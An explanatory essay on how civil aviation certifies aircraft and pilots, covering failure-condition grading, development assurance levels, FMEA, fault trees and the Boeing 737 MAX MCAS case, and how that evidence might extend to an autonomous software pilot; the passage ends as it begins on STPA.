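# How aviation justifies trust in aircraft and pilots, and how the same evidence could apply to software pilots

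## What does aviation accept as proof that an aircraft or a pilot can be trusted?

In civil aviation, a public authority must accept evidence that an aircraft's design is safe before the aircraft can enter service, and evidence of a pilot's knowledge and skill before the pilot can fly it. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. A design that meets the airworthiness rules receives a type certificate, and a person who meets the licensing rules receives a licence. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, call the two requirements "safe to fly" and "flown safely".

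Aviation accepts different evidence for aircraft and pilots. Engineers support an aircraft's type certificate with analyses, tests and records of how they developed the design. A would-be pilot takes a knowledge test and then flies with an examiner, who grades the performance against published standards. The FAA wrote those standards into its licensing rules in an April 2024 final rule, which its *Airman Certification Standards and Practical Test Standards for Airmen* (2024) later corrected.

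The operator, usually an airline, needs its own approval and is responsible for putting a suitably trained pilot into a properly maintained aircraft. Under the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), commuter and on-demand operators, commercial air tour companies and certain manufacturers must also run a safety management system, a standing process for finding hazards and acting on them.

Oversight continues after approval. Investigators examine accidents and incidents, and regulators revise the rules in response. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, lists this practice among the likely reasons for the industry's good record. The process can be slow. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest revision of the system safety rules for large aeroplanes, addresses four recommendations from the US accident investigator, two of which date from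 1999.

Approval of the aircraft and approval of the pilot have never been fully separate. In guidance published with *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, EASA treats equipment design, licensing and operating procedures as complementary. It also admits that some flight-deck designs known to provoke crew errors were accepted in the past on the assumption that training would make up for them.

### Rules, means of compliance and standards

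The central rule for large aeroplanes (the "transport category", under Part 25 of the US regulations) is section 25.1309, which requires that any catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people aboard. The rule does not define "extremely improbable" numerically or give a method for showing that a design complies.

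The rules are separate from the means of compliance, which are methods the authority has said it will accept for showing that a design meets a rule. The FAA publishes these in advisory circulars, and EASA publishes them as Acceptable Means of Compliance. The FAA's circular for section 25.1309, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), does not have the force of law, and a manufacturer may propose another method. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) also allows alternatives, but only if they meet the requirements, ensure an equivalent level of safety and win the agency's approval for the particular product.

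Most of the engineering detail is in industry standards written by expert committees. RTCA, a US body, issues DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, issues matching documents under its own numbers; DO-178, for example, is also ED-12. SAE International issues ARP4754, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761, on assessing their safety. None of these bodies can certify an aircraft, but their documents gain official weight when an authority recognises them as an acceptable way to comply. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinctions for technology in general: an acknowledged authority sets regulations, an independent body checks conformity with them, and standards offer guidance on proving that conformity.

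According to Rushby, the authority and the manufacturer first agree on the certification basis, which consists of the applicable rules and any special conditions (extra rules for novel features). The manufacturer then proposes its means of compliance, or how it will show that it meets those rules. Authorities certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, so they always assess what a program does in a particular machine. In the United States, FAA-approved engineers employed by the companies do much of the checking. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest, but argues that these engineers may know their own system better than an outside reviewer could.

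New kinds of aircraft go through the same process. EASA wrote a special condition for vertical take-off aircraft, and EUROCAE's *Guidance for Common mode analysis for lift* (2025) explains how to apply it to the lift and thrust systems of electric ones.

Rushby sees a weakness in these standards because the people who decide what evidence to require presumably argue about why it is enough, but generally don't write the argument down. An applicant with a new technique then has to show that it satisfies the "intent" of an objective when nobody has stated the intent.

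### Random failures and systematic errors

Pumps wear out and circuits burn through. Engineers can estimate the rate of these physical breakdowns, called random failures, from test and service records, and protect against them with a spare. Suppose two independent pumps each fail about once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The chance of both failing within the same hour is then about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰.

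A systematic error is a mistake in requirements or design. If the engineers who specified a flight computer overlooked some combination of speed and altitude, every copy of the computer will give the same wrong output when that combination occurs. Adding a second identical computer does not protect against this, and the multiplication above is no longer valid. One commenter in EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) wrote that a development error can defeat several identical redundant systems without any failure. For the same reason, the FAA does not count errors as failures, although errors may cause them.

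The failure rate of a system's parts is poor evidence about its design. Engineers can check a simple system for design mistakes by testing it exhaustively. For a complex, integrated system, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical, and it allows development assurance instead, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The rigour of this work increases with the severity of what could go wrong, with development assurance levels running from A (strictest) to E.

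How the two kinds of evidence relate is not fully settled. EASA holds that, for development errors, a target such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process. It proposed making that level an explicit safety objective, but withdrew the wording after Airbus and others objected. Rushby calls the relation a conundrum, because the targets are failure rates while the evidence for software is evidence of correctness, and it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should imply a lower failure rate.

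### How rare is rare enough

For large aeroplanes, the FAA and EASA require more severe failure conditions to be less likely. Below the three grades in the table are minor conditions, which may be fairly frequent, and conditions with no effect on safety, which have no probability requirement.

| Severity | Typical effect | Required likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
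| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too burdened to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable, and never from a single failure | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

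A probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour means one occurrence in a billion hours, far beyond what a test programme could observe. The figure came out of some rough arithmetic. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those came from aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. They later assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance equally among them:

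10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

EASA gives much the same derivation and describes the figure of a hundred catastrophic failure conditions as an arbitrary assumption. Rushby reports another derivation of the 10⁻⁹ figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten catastrophic failure conditions each, the probability of each condition can be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour if none is to occur in the life of the fleet. These assumptions are now dated, because recent types have production runs in the thousands and longer lives. The FAA keeps the value because the safety achieved in service has remained acceptable.

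The FAA therefore treats meeting the number as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough, and does not let a calculation overrule experience showing that the failure does happen. The ban on single failures is stricter. Engineers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must design the aircraft so that losing that part is not catastrophic. One of the few exceptions covers failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude they would not occur, and the FAA forbids using probabilities to make that judgement.

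Smaller aeroplanes face looser targets. The US rule for them, *14 CFR § 23.2510*, uses the same severity levels but does not explicitly ban catastrophic single failures. For the lightest aircraft, *14 CFR § 22.135* (2025) requires only that a likely failure not cause loss of control.

### The anchors

A "trustworthiness anchor" is any kind of evidence that aviation already treats as a reason to trust an aircraft, a part or a person. The term is unofficial, as regulators have no common name for these kinds of evidence.

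| Anchor | What it gives reason to believe |
|---|---|
| Systems certification | The designers have found the dangerous failure conditions and made each one suitably rare |
| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists each way a part can fail and traces the effect upward | The foreseeable failures of individual parts have known and tolerable effects |
| Software certification | The code does what its requirements state |
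| Hardware certification | The electronics perform their specified function, and the developers have looked for design errors in them |
| Formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a model or program | A stated property holds in every case the model covers |
| Pilot licensing | A particular person has shown the knowledge, skill and judgement the task demands |
| Test and service experience | The system has worked in the conditions it has met so far |

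Licensing differs from the other kinds of proof listed here because it concerns a person. It is the only one that aviation uses to vouch for someone's judgement in situations nobody specified in advance.

### When the pilot is software

An autopilot does not change the division between machine and person. The pilot chooses a heading, an altitude or a route, the autopilot follows it, and the pilot takes over if the result looks wrong. Its failures can be catastrophic, so engineers analyse it as they would any other system. A software pilot makes the decisions that a licensed pilot now makes, such as whether to turn back and where to land. Patchett and colleagues draw a similar distinction between supervised operation, where a human directs the on-board autopilot, and autonomous operation, where the human sets high-level objectives and the on-board system makes most of the significant decisions.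 Even an aircraft with a human at a ground station needs such software, because the radio link may fail.

Existing methods of analysis are poorly suited to assessing decisions. Engineers typically ask whether a system could perform a function when it isn't wanted, fail to perform it when it is, or perform it incorrectly. Patchett and colleagues point out that these questions are of little help in assessing choices that used to belong to the pilot, because certification of a crewed aircraft does not cover the pilot's decisions. If an autopilot should hold a heading of 090 and the aeroplane drifts to 120, something is clearly wrong, but if a software pilot picks the shorter of two poor fields to land in, assessors can't judge that choice until someone defines what a wrong one would have been.

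The safety case for an aircraft has always assumed a competent human crew. EASA lets the manufacturer assume that the crew is qualified and trained on the equipment. When a safety analysis relies on the crew to deal with a failure, the FAA says the applicant must verify that the aircraft gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the action as done. It includes no probability of crew error because the FAA does not consider such estimates feasible.

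EASA gives crews generous credit for being able to assess changing conditions and make reasoned decisions, even though it also reports that accident analyses have found crew performance and error to be significant factors in most accidents to transport aeroplanes. This credit is tolerable because licensing, training and the operator's procedures support the crew.

Without a human pilot, the analysis has no licensed person to rely on. An installed system has to respond to failures instead, so the evidence for the aircraft has to cover what the licence used to cover. The standard of proof also changes. The analysis put no number on the human's response, but a software pilot whose mistake could destroy the aeroplane would, on an ordinary reading of section 25.1309, belong in the bottom row of the severity table. There is a decent reason for some of this difference, though it can look like a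 double standard. A flaw in a software pilot is a systematic error present in every aeroplane in the fleet, while a human pilot's lapse affects only one cockpit.

Suppose a single-engine cargo aeroplane is flying with nobody aboard and a software pilot in command when its engine fails in cruise. The aeroplane can glide for some minutes, during which the software pilot must choose a landing site and reach it. A real aeroplane of this kind might well come under the looser rules for small aircraft, but this example uses the large-aeroplane targets, which are the strictest. A crash could still kill people on the ground, and the FAA by default classes as catastrophic any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Patchett and colleagues raise the possibility of designing an uncrewed aircraft to crash safely, but this one has no such feature. If the software pilot chooses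 a site the aeroplane cannot reach, the outcome therefore counts as catastrophic.

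## How does systems certification decide how much proof a function needs?

A developer must give the authority far more evidence for a function whose failure would be catastrophic than for one whose failure would be major. Engineers determine how much evidence a function needs, and what that requires of each computer and program, by following SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). They use it with ARP4761A, which provides the safety assessment methods. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds recommendations for putting the process into practice, which are not regulatory requirements.

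### From a list of functions to a level

The process starts with a list of what the aircraft has to do, such as steer, slow down on the runway and show the crew how much fuel is left. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if the aircraft lost it or performed it wrongly. This is called a functional hazard assessment. Engineers should begin it early, while the design can still change, and they can do so because, as the FAA points out, failure conditions for the whole aeroplane do not depend on how its systems work. They then repeat the exercise for each system. They also look at related functions together, because several conditions that are minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic if they occur at once.

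Next they grade each failure condition by its effects on the aeroplane, the crew, the passengers and other people. The grade can be more severe in bad weather or on a long diversion, and less severe if a second system does a similar job or the crew can recognise and correct the failure.

A function's worst failure condition sets its development assurance level: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. Engineers then assign levels to the items (individual pieces of software or electronic hardware) that carry out the function. If one program performs a level A function alone, it is also level A, and its developers must meet the longest list of objectives in DO-178.

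Validation checks that the requirements are complete and correct, and verification checks that the finished system meets them. Validation deserves particular care because, according to Rushby, most software errors come from incorrect requirements. A program that pumps fuel between tanks can meet its requirements exactly and still endanger the aeroplane if those requirements omit the engines' need for a constant supply.

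### Credit for independence

A developer can sometimes build an item to a lower level than its function. If a catastrophe requires two independent functions to go wrong, the developer can usually build one to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. Airbus noted, in comments published by EASA, that the agency accepts using a system's architecture to justify lower levels in this way. The 2023 revision moved the detailed rules from ARP4754 to ARP4761A, so a manufacturer's argument now depends on both documents, as Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* observes.

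Two copies of one program earn no credit, since they contain the same mistakes. The previous edition, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010), lists two kinds of independence that engineers have to consider. Functional independence means the functions have different requirements, so one mistaken requirement cannot affect both. Item development independence means the items are developed differently enough, for instance by separate teams using different languages or processors, that the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both.

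The FAA also counts several failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

### Grading the landing decision

The cargo aeroplane's function "choose a landing site after engine failure" can go wrong in at least three ways, one of which needs splitting in two.

| Failure condition | Effect | Grade | Level implied |
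|---|---|---|---|
| No landing site chosen | The aeroplane glides into whatever lies ahead | Catastrophic | A |
| Unsuitable site chosen without warning | The aeroplane flies under full control to a place where it cannot land safely | Catastrophic | A |
| Site chosen late, with a suitable one still in reach | Less height in hand for wind or a poor approach | Major, or hazardous if very little height remains | C or B |
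| Site chosen too late, with none in reach | The same as choosing no site | Catastrophic | A |

The worst grade determines the level, so the function is level A. A manufacturer might dispute this, because the FAA counts two or more deaths as "multiple fatalities", and an empty aeroplane that crashes in open country may kill nobody. But it would have to persuade the FAA to depart from its default grade for a failure that prevents a safe landing.

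Suppose an aeroplane's engine stops 1,200 metres above the ground. If the aeroplane glides at 40 metres per second and travels ten metres forward for each metre it sinks, it can cover 12 kilometres in five minutes. If the only suitable landing site is 6 kilometres behind it and it keeps flying away, it must turn back within 75 seconds. By then the site is 9 kilometres away, and the aeroplane has just enough height left to glide that far. Wind and the height lost in turning would shorten the time available.

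An engineer might therefore require the software pilot to choose a landing site within 60 seconds. But if the site were 8 kilometres behind, it would be out of reach after 50 seconds. Software that always met the deadline would pass verification and could still crash the aeroplane. Validation should catch this and lead to a better requirement, such as choosing while a suitable site is still within reach with height to spare.

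Independence helps more when the software pilot fails to choose a landing site than when it chooses an unsuitable one. A simple timer can detect that no site has been chosen and hand over to a separate function that picks the nearest site on a stored list. If that function is truly independent of the one it replaces, developers could build both to level B. An unsuitable choice is harder to detect because the software pilot appears to be working normally. Another function would have to calculate the glide and check the ground separately, and if it used the same wind estimate and map, it would probably accept the same unsuitable field.

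The site-choosing computer's hardware could also fail unnoticed long before the engine stops. The FAA gives an example in which a catastrophe requires one hidden failure and one other failure. If the other failure occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance that the hidden failure is already present must be no more than 10⁻⁴, since 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is plausible to assume for the engine here. This calculation doesn't cover a design error, which would be present on every flight.

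### How Boeing graded MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented recent case of a manufacturer assigning the wrong grade in this process. The FAA approved the plane in March 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. The MAX's new engines pushed the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail.

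According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS pushed the nose down when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reported a high angle of attack. A high reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

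Boeing graded unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as its limit allowed. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately trim away the extra control force and follow a memorised procedure where one applied. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them across all its models.

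The FAA later convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), JATR traced how quickly pilots were expected to react to guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. JATR found no study supporting the guidance, but it did find a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even with events they were expecting.

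During development, Boeing also extended MCAS from high speeds to low speeds after flight tests revealed unacceptable behaviour near the stall. The movement limit rose to 2.5 degrees, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), as quoted by AirInsight. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS takes about nine seconds to move that far. Boeing had pilots try the change in a simulator in 2016 and kept the grade, but JATR found no documented safety analysis of the later software versions.

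The simulator tests had a serious gap because Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating whatever might have caused MCAS to move it. A false angle-of-attack reading would also shake the captain's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but Boeing's pilots faced none of this. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests covered movement to the maximum, while AirlineRatings reports that the Indonesian investigators found no test of the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or of repeated activation. The increase in the maximum may explain the discrepancy.

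Boeing graded the condition as major on the assumption that pilots would cope, and that grade exempted it from some of the analysis that might have exposed the mistake. KNKT, the Indonesian investigator, found that a major grade did not require Boeing to examine the condition with FMEA or a fault tree. The ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply either. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, KNKT noted that reliance on one sensor had passed as meeting all the certification requirements.

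Other checks also missed what a single wrong sensor could do once Boeing added MCAS. Boeing had already analysed a worse fault, with one sensor lost and the other wrong, and classed it as catastrophic, so it did not revisit that analysis for MCAS. The rules for modified aircraft focus on changes and the areas they affect, and Boeing had not changed the sensors. JATR also found that descriptions of MCAS were scattered across many documents and that the FAA had delegated the related safety documents to Boeing's own authorised staff. That weakens Rushby's defence of company engineers as checkers. However, JATR objected to the FAA knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, not to delegation itself.

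### The two accidents

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, briefly extended the flaps, and retracted them again. They then countered more than 20 further activations in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people aboard died.

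On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. After MCAS activated twice, the crew appear to have cut electric power to the stabiliser trim, which was part of the expected procedure. But the nose was still trimmed down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Judging by the flight data, the power seems to have been back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people aboard died.

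A different crew had flown the Lion Air aeroplane with the same fault on its previous flight and landed safely after cutting the trim power, so Boeing had some reason to think that pilots could overcome the failure. But that crew let MCAS act several times first, and the captain turned the power back on once before cutting it for good. The NTSB concluded that none of the crews on the three flights responded as Boeing had assumed. The Indonesian investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance and the crew's performance, so the hazard grade was one of several causes.

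### What the reviews asked for and what changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond immediately, and to reassess their existing aeroplanes in the same way. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that tell the crew which action to take first.

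JATR asked the FAA to base expected pilot reaction times on scientific studies and to assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew. It also recommended that the FAA examine all major hazards that depend mainly on crew action, to see whether any could be catastrophic. For MCAS, this would have meant grading the failure on the assumption that the pilot might respond late or be confused.

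The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement as the first three safety issues in the summary of its review of the aeroplane. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much. MCAS now acts only once for each high reading and cannot move the stabiliser too far for pilots to hold the nose up with the control column.

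Section 115 of the 2020 Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act led the FAA to ask applicants for clear documentation of technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times to those failures. The request appears in the FAA's 2024 advisory circular, which replaced one from 1988. Working groups had recommended much of the revision in 2001 and 2010, before the accidents, and JATR complained that the delay let manufacturers keep using outdated guidance.

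Under the new circular, manufacturers may still use crew action to lower the severity of a failure, but not as a substitute for appropriate system design. They must also consider what happens if the crew respond late or do nothing. However, they may assume that a crew with a clear warning and a manageable workload will respond correctly.

### Taking the pilot out

Because so many grades depend on the crew, a manufacturer that replaces the pilot with software must reassess every failure condition that a pilot was supposed to notice or correct, in addition to adding a new level A function.

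If the autopilot on a crewed aeroplane stops working in cruise, a warning sounds, the pilot takes the controls and the workload rises slightly. This is a minor condition and implies level D. On the cargo aeroplane, the autopilot carries out the software pilot's decisions and nobody can take over from it. The aeroplane would soon go out of control, so the same failure is catastrophic and implies level A. The autopilot may be physically identical and just as reliable, but its developers now need much stronger evidence that they have found its design errors. They could instead add a second, independent means of control and build both to level B. The electrical supply also needs reassessing, because a power cut would now have the same result.

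A software pilot could take over some of the human's work as a safeguard. Engineers could measure its response to thousands of combinations of faults and warnings, which would be an advantage because a safety analysis includes no figure for crew error. But it would need its own sources of information. On both MAX flights, the co-pilot's instruments disagreed with the captain's, which gave the crew at least a clue that a sensor was wrong. A software pilot that relied on the same faulty sensor as MCAS would have had no data showing that it should intervene. If another system's safety assessment counts on the software pilot to prevent a catastrophe, the software pilot's developers must treat that intervention as a safety function, with its own assurance level and proof that it is independent of the other system.

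## What do failure modes and effects analysis and fault trees show?

Once engineers have graded a failure condition, they know how rare it has to be. To show that a design meets that limit, they need to know how its parts can fail, how often, and in what combinations. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with one part and traces the effect of its failure up to the whole aeroplane. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. ARP4761A covers both, along with methods for checking whether supposedly independent parts could fail together.

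### FMEA, one row at a time

In a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineer divides the system into parts and lists the ways each part can fail, called failure modes. For each mode, the engineer records how often it happens, its effects locally and on the aeroplane, and how the crew, a mechanic or another system would detect it. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) explains that a failure's effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up. For example, if a cracked joint stops a processor, the stopped processor is a failure mode of the computer.

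Suppose the cargo aeroplane's flight computer has two identical channels, either of which can run the software pilot and control the aeroplane. The aeroplane also has a position sensor, and a terrain camera that it uses only to inspect landing sites after an engine failure. Part of its FMEA might look like this, with invented failure rates.

| Part and failure mode | Rate per hour | Local effect | Effect on the aeroplane | Means of detection |
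|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight computer: one channel's processor stops | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | Channel lost | None if the other channel works; loss of control if it doesn't | The other channel stops receiving a regular signal |
| Flight computer: one channel's power supply fails | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Channel lost | As above | As above |
| Position sensor: reading is 800 metres off | 10⁻⁶ | Wrong position | After engine failure, a glide to the wrong place | Comparison with a second sensor |
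| Terrain camera: picture freezes | 10⁻⁶ | Old picture repeats | After engine failure, a field chosen from a picture of somewhere else | None in normal flight; a test on the ground |

The last column affects the calculation. The camera could freeze weeks before anyone needs it. If mechanics test it every 100 hours, the chance that it has already frozen climbs to about 10⁻⁴ just before each test, which is right at the limit worked out earlier for a hidden failure combined with an engine failure. Testing the camera before every one-hour flight would reduce the chance to about 10⁻⁶.

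Some other industries use a different form of FMEA. Sulaman and colleagues scored each failure in a car's collision-avoidance system from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detectability, then multiplied the scores to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 125. This number is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, but aircraft engineers need failure rates because they have to compare the result with a probability target.

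FMEA is well suited to finding dependence on a single part. In the 737 MAX, tracing the effects of an angle-of-attack sensor that read too high would have led to MCAS moving the stabiliser. The engineer would still have had to judge how the pilots would respond, and Boeing's assumption about that was wrong.

### From the table to the tree

FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, so engineers use fault trees to study combinations. Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The engineer puts the unwanted event at the top, asks what could cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until reaching basic events, such as the failures listed in an FMEA.

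Logic gates connect the levels of a fault tree. An OR gate means that any one of the inputs is enough to cause the event above it. For two independent inputs with probabilities p and q, the probability of that event is p + q − pq, which is almost exactly p + q when both are small. An AND gate means that all the inputs have to occur, and for two independent inputs the probability is p × q.

For the cargo aeroplane, take "both flight computer channels lost" as the top event. With nobody aboard to take over, this is catastrophic whether or not the engine is running. A channel is lost if its processor or its power supply fails, so over a one-hour flight:

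6 × 10⁻⁶ + 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵

Both channels have to fail to cause the top event:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is ten times better than the target of 10⁻⁹, but the margin shrinks on longer flights. Over ten hours, each channel has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing, so the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁸ per flight, or 10⁻⁹ per hour on average, which leaves no margin.

Engineers also identify the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. This tree has four, each containing two failures: both processors, both power supplies, and the two combinations of one channel's processor and the other's power supply. A cut set with only one failure would violate the ban on catastrophic single failures.

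### When both channels fail for the same reason

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the channels fail independently. Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also stops the other channel, such as water dripping into the bay that houses them both. The shared failures occur at 1% of 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the total becomes:

10⁻⁷ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷

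The aeroplane now misses the target by a factor of a hundred, and almost all of the risk comes from the shared 1%. A third channel in the same bay would not help, because the water would stop it too. Making the parts ten times more reliable would reduce the total only to about 10⁻⁸ if the shared proportion stayed the same.

The original parts could meet the target only if fewer than one in 10,000 of each channel's failures were shared. Nobody could confirm that by testing, because a channel would have to run for about a billion hours to produce 10,000 failures. Engineers therefore search the design for things the channels have in common. ARP4761A divides this search, called common-cause analysis, into three parts.

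Zonal safety analysis examines what is installed in each area of the aircraft. According to *ARP4761A Introduction*, a guide from the training company AFuzion, engineers look for poor installation, interference between systems and possible maintenance errors. On the cargo aeroplane, they might find a drain pipe running above the computer bay.

Particular risks analysis covers events from outside the systems under study, including fire, leaking fluids, bird strikes and lightning. Designers usually protect against these events by putting duplicate systems far apart, but this is not always possible. For example, a fragment from a burst engine may hit another engine wherever the designers route the wiring.

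Common mode analysis tests each claim that two things are independent. Engineers work through a list of possible shared sources of failure, including the requirements, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance. If two channels use the same processor, a flaw in it could stop both.

### Design errors in the tree

Authorities have disagreed about whether careful development is enough to deal with shared design errors, or whether the aircraft must also be able to survive an error that gets through. Experts from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities worked on the question from 2022 to 2025 and set out their common position in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. They agreed that manufacturers need both development assurance, which makes errors less likely, and "error tolerance",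 which limits the harm from those that remain.

A manufacturer can draw a separate fault tree whose basic events are development errors instead of breakdowns, to find where one error could defeat two supposedly independent parts. The authorities do not allow numerical probabilities for the errors in such a tree.

The Certification Management Team describes an invented flap system with a command computer and a monitoring computer. Losing the flaps without a warning would be catastrophic. The error tree shows that the processor in the monitoring computer helps release the flap brakes and runs the check for flaps that fail to move. One design error in that processor could therefore stop the flaps and disable the check, so the manufacturer has to change the design. Both computers also contain identical input/output chips, but the example accepts this for the flap position data because the data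 carry a check code, which lets the receiving system detect a corrupted value and use a safe one instead.

The authorities call this assessment inherently subjective and recommend starting it early, while the design is still easy to change. They also accept that complete protection may be impractical in a system as complex as fly-by-wire controls, where computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. In that case the manufacturer must reduce the remaining exposure as far as practical and justify it.

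### Accidents in which nothing breaks

An FMEA row begins with a part that has failed, so the method can easily miss accidents in which every part worked as specified. Thomas (2017), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that overran a runway, crashed and caught fire. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow the aeroplane on the ground, until criteria indicating a landing were met. These included a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The landing was not normal, and the reversers did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown, with the pilots unable to override the software.

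An FMEA of the reversers would cover a jammed mechanism or a broken sensor. The engineer doing it would normally take the specification as given and not question whether 6.3 tons was the right threshold.

Something similar could happen on the cargo aeroplane. When the engine stops, so does the generator, and the electrical system saves the battery by switching off equipment that isn't essential in cruise. The designers classed the terrain camera as non-essential because the aeroplane doesn't use it in cruise, so the software pilot would lose the camera at the only time it needed it. An engineer filling in the row for a failed generator might write "non-essential equipment switched off, as designed" and go on to the next row.

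A software pilot can also make bad decisions. It might have a working camera, an accurate position and a correct wind estimate, and still choose a short, sloping field over a longer, flatter one. An FMEA of the parts would not include this mistake because no part has failed.

### Adapting FMEA to software

One solution is to analyse functions instead of parts. In a functional FMEA, the engineer asks what would happen if a function stopped or went wrong, without first identifying a broken component. Software FMEA works in much the same way. Sulaman and colleagues point out that software often behaves incorrectly rather than failing in the traditional sense.

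The engineer then needs a list of ways for software to go wrong. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, report that there is limited guidance on this and describe one set of prompts, from a method called SHARD: omission, commission, early, late and value. Consider the function "judge whether a field is clear":

- **Omission:** the software pilot reaches no judgement.
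- **Commission:** it starts assessing fields during a normal flight and diverts to one.
- **Early:** it judges the field from too high up to see wires.
- **Late:** it reaches a judgement after the field has gone out of gliding range.
- **Value:** it judges a field clear when a fence runs across it.

This is useful for finding hazards and writing requirements, but two columns of the FMEA table become hard to fill. The first is the failure rate. Fenn and colleagues say there is no broadly accepted way to work out failure rates for machine-learned components. They mention one 2020 project that claimed to have done it but withheld the explanation of its method. Sulaman and colleagues filled the equivalent column with a score based partly on the software's complexity. That score is a judgement and could not support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

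The other difficult column is the means of detection. A missing answer is easier to notice than a wrong one, and Fenn and colleagues expect this to be true of learned components too. They know of little evidence that such components can diagnose their own errors.

### STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson began developing in the 2000s, treats safety as a control problem. The *STPA Handbook* contrasts this with the traditional approach of dividing a system into components and examining each one separately.

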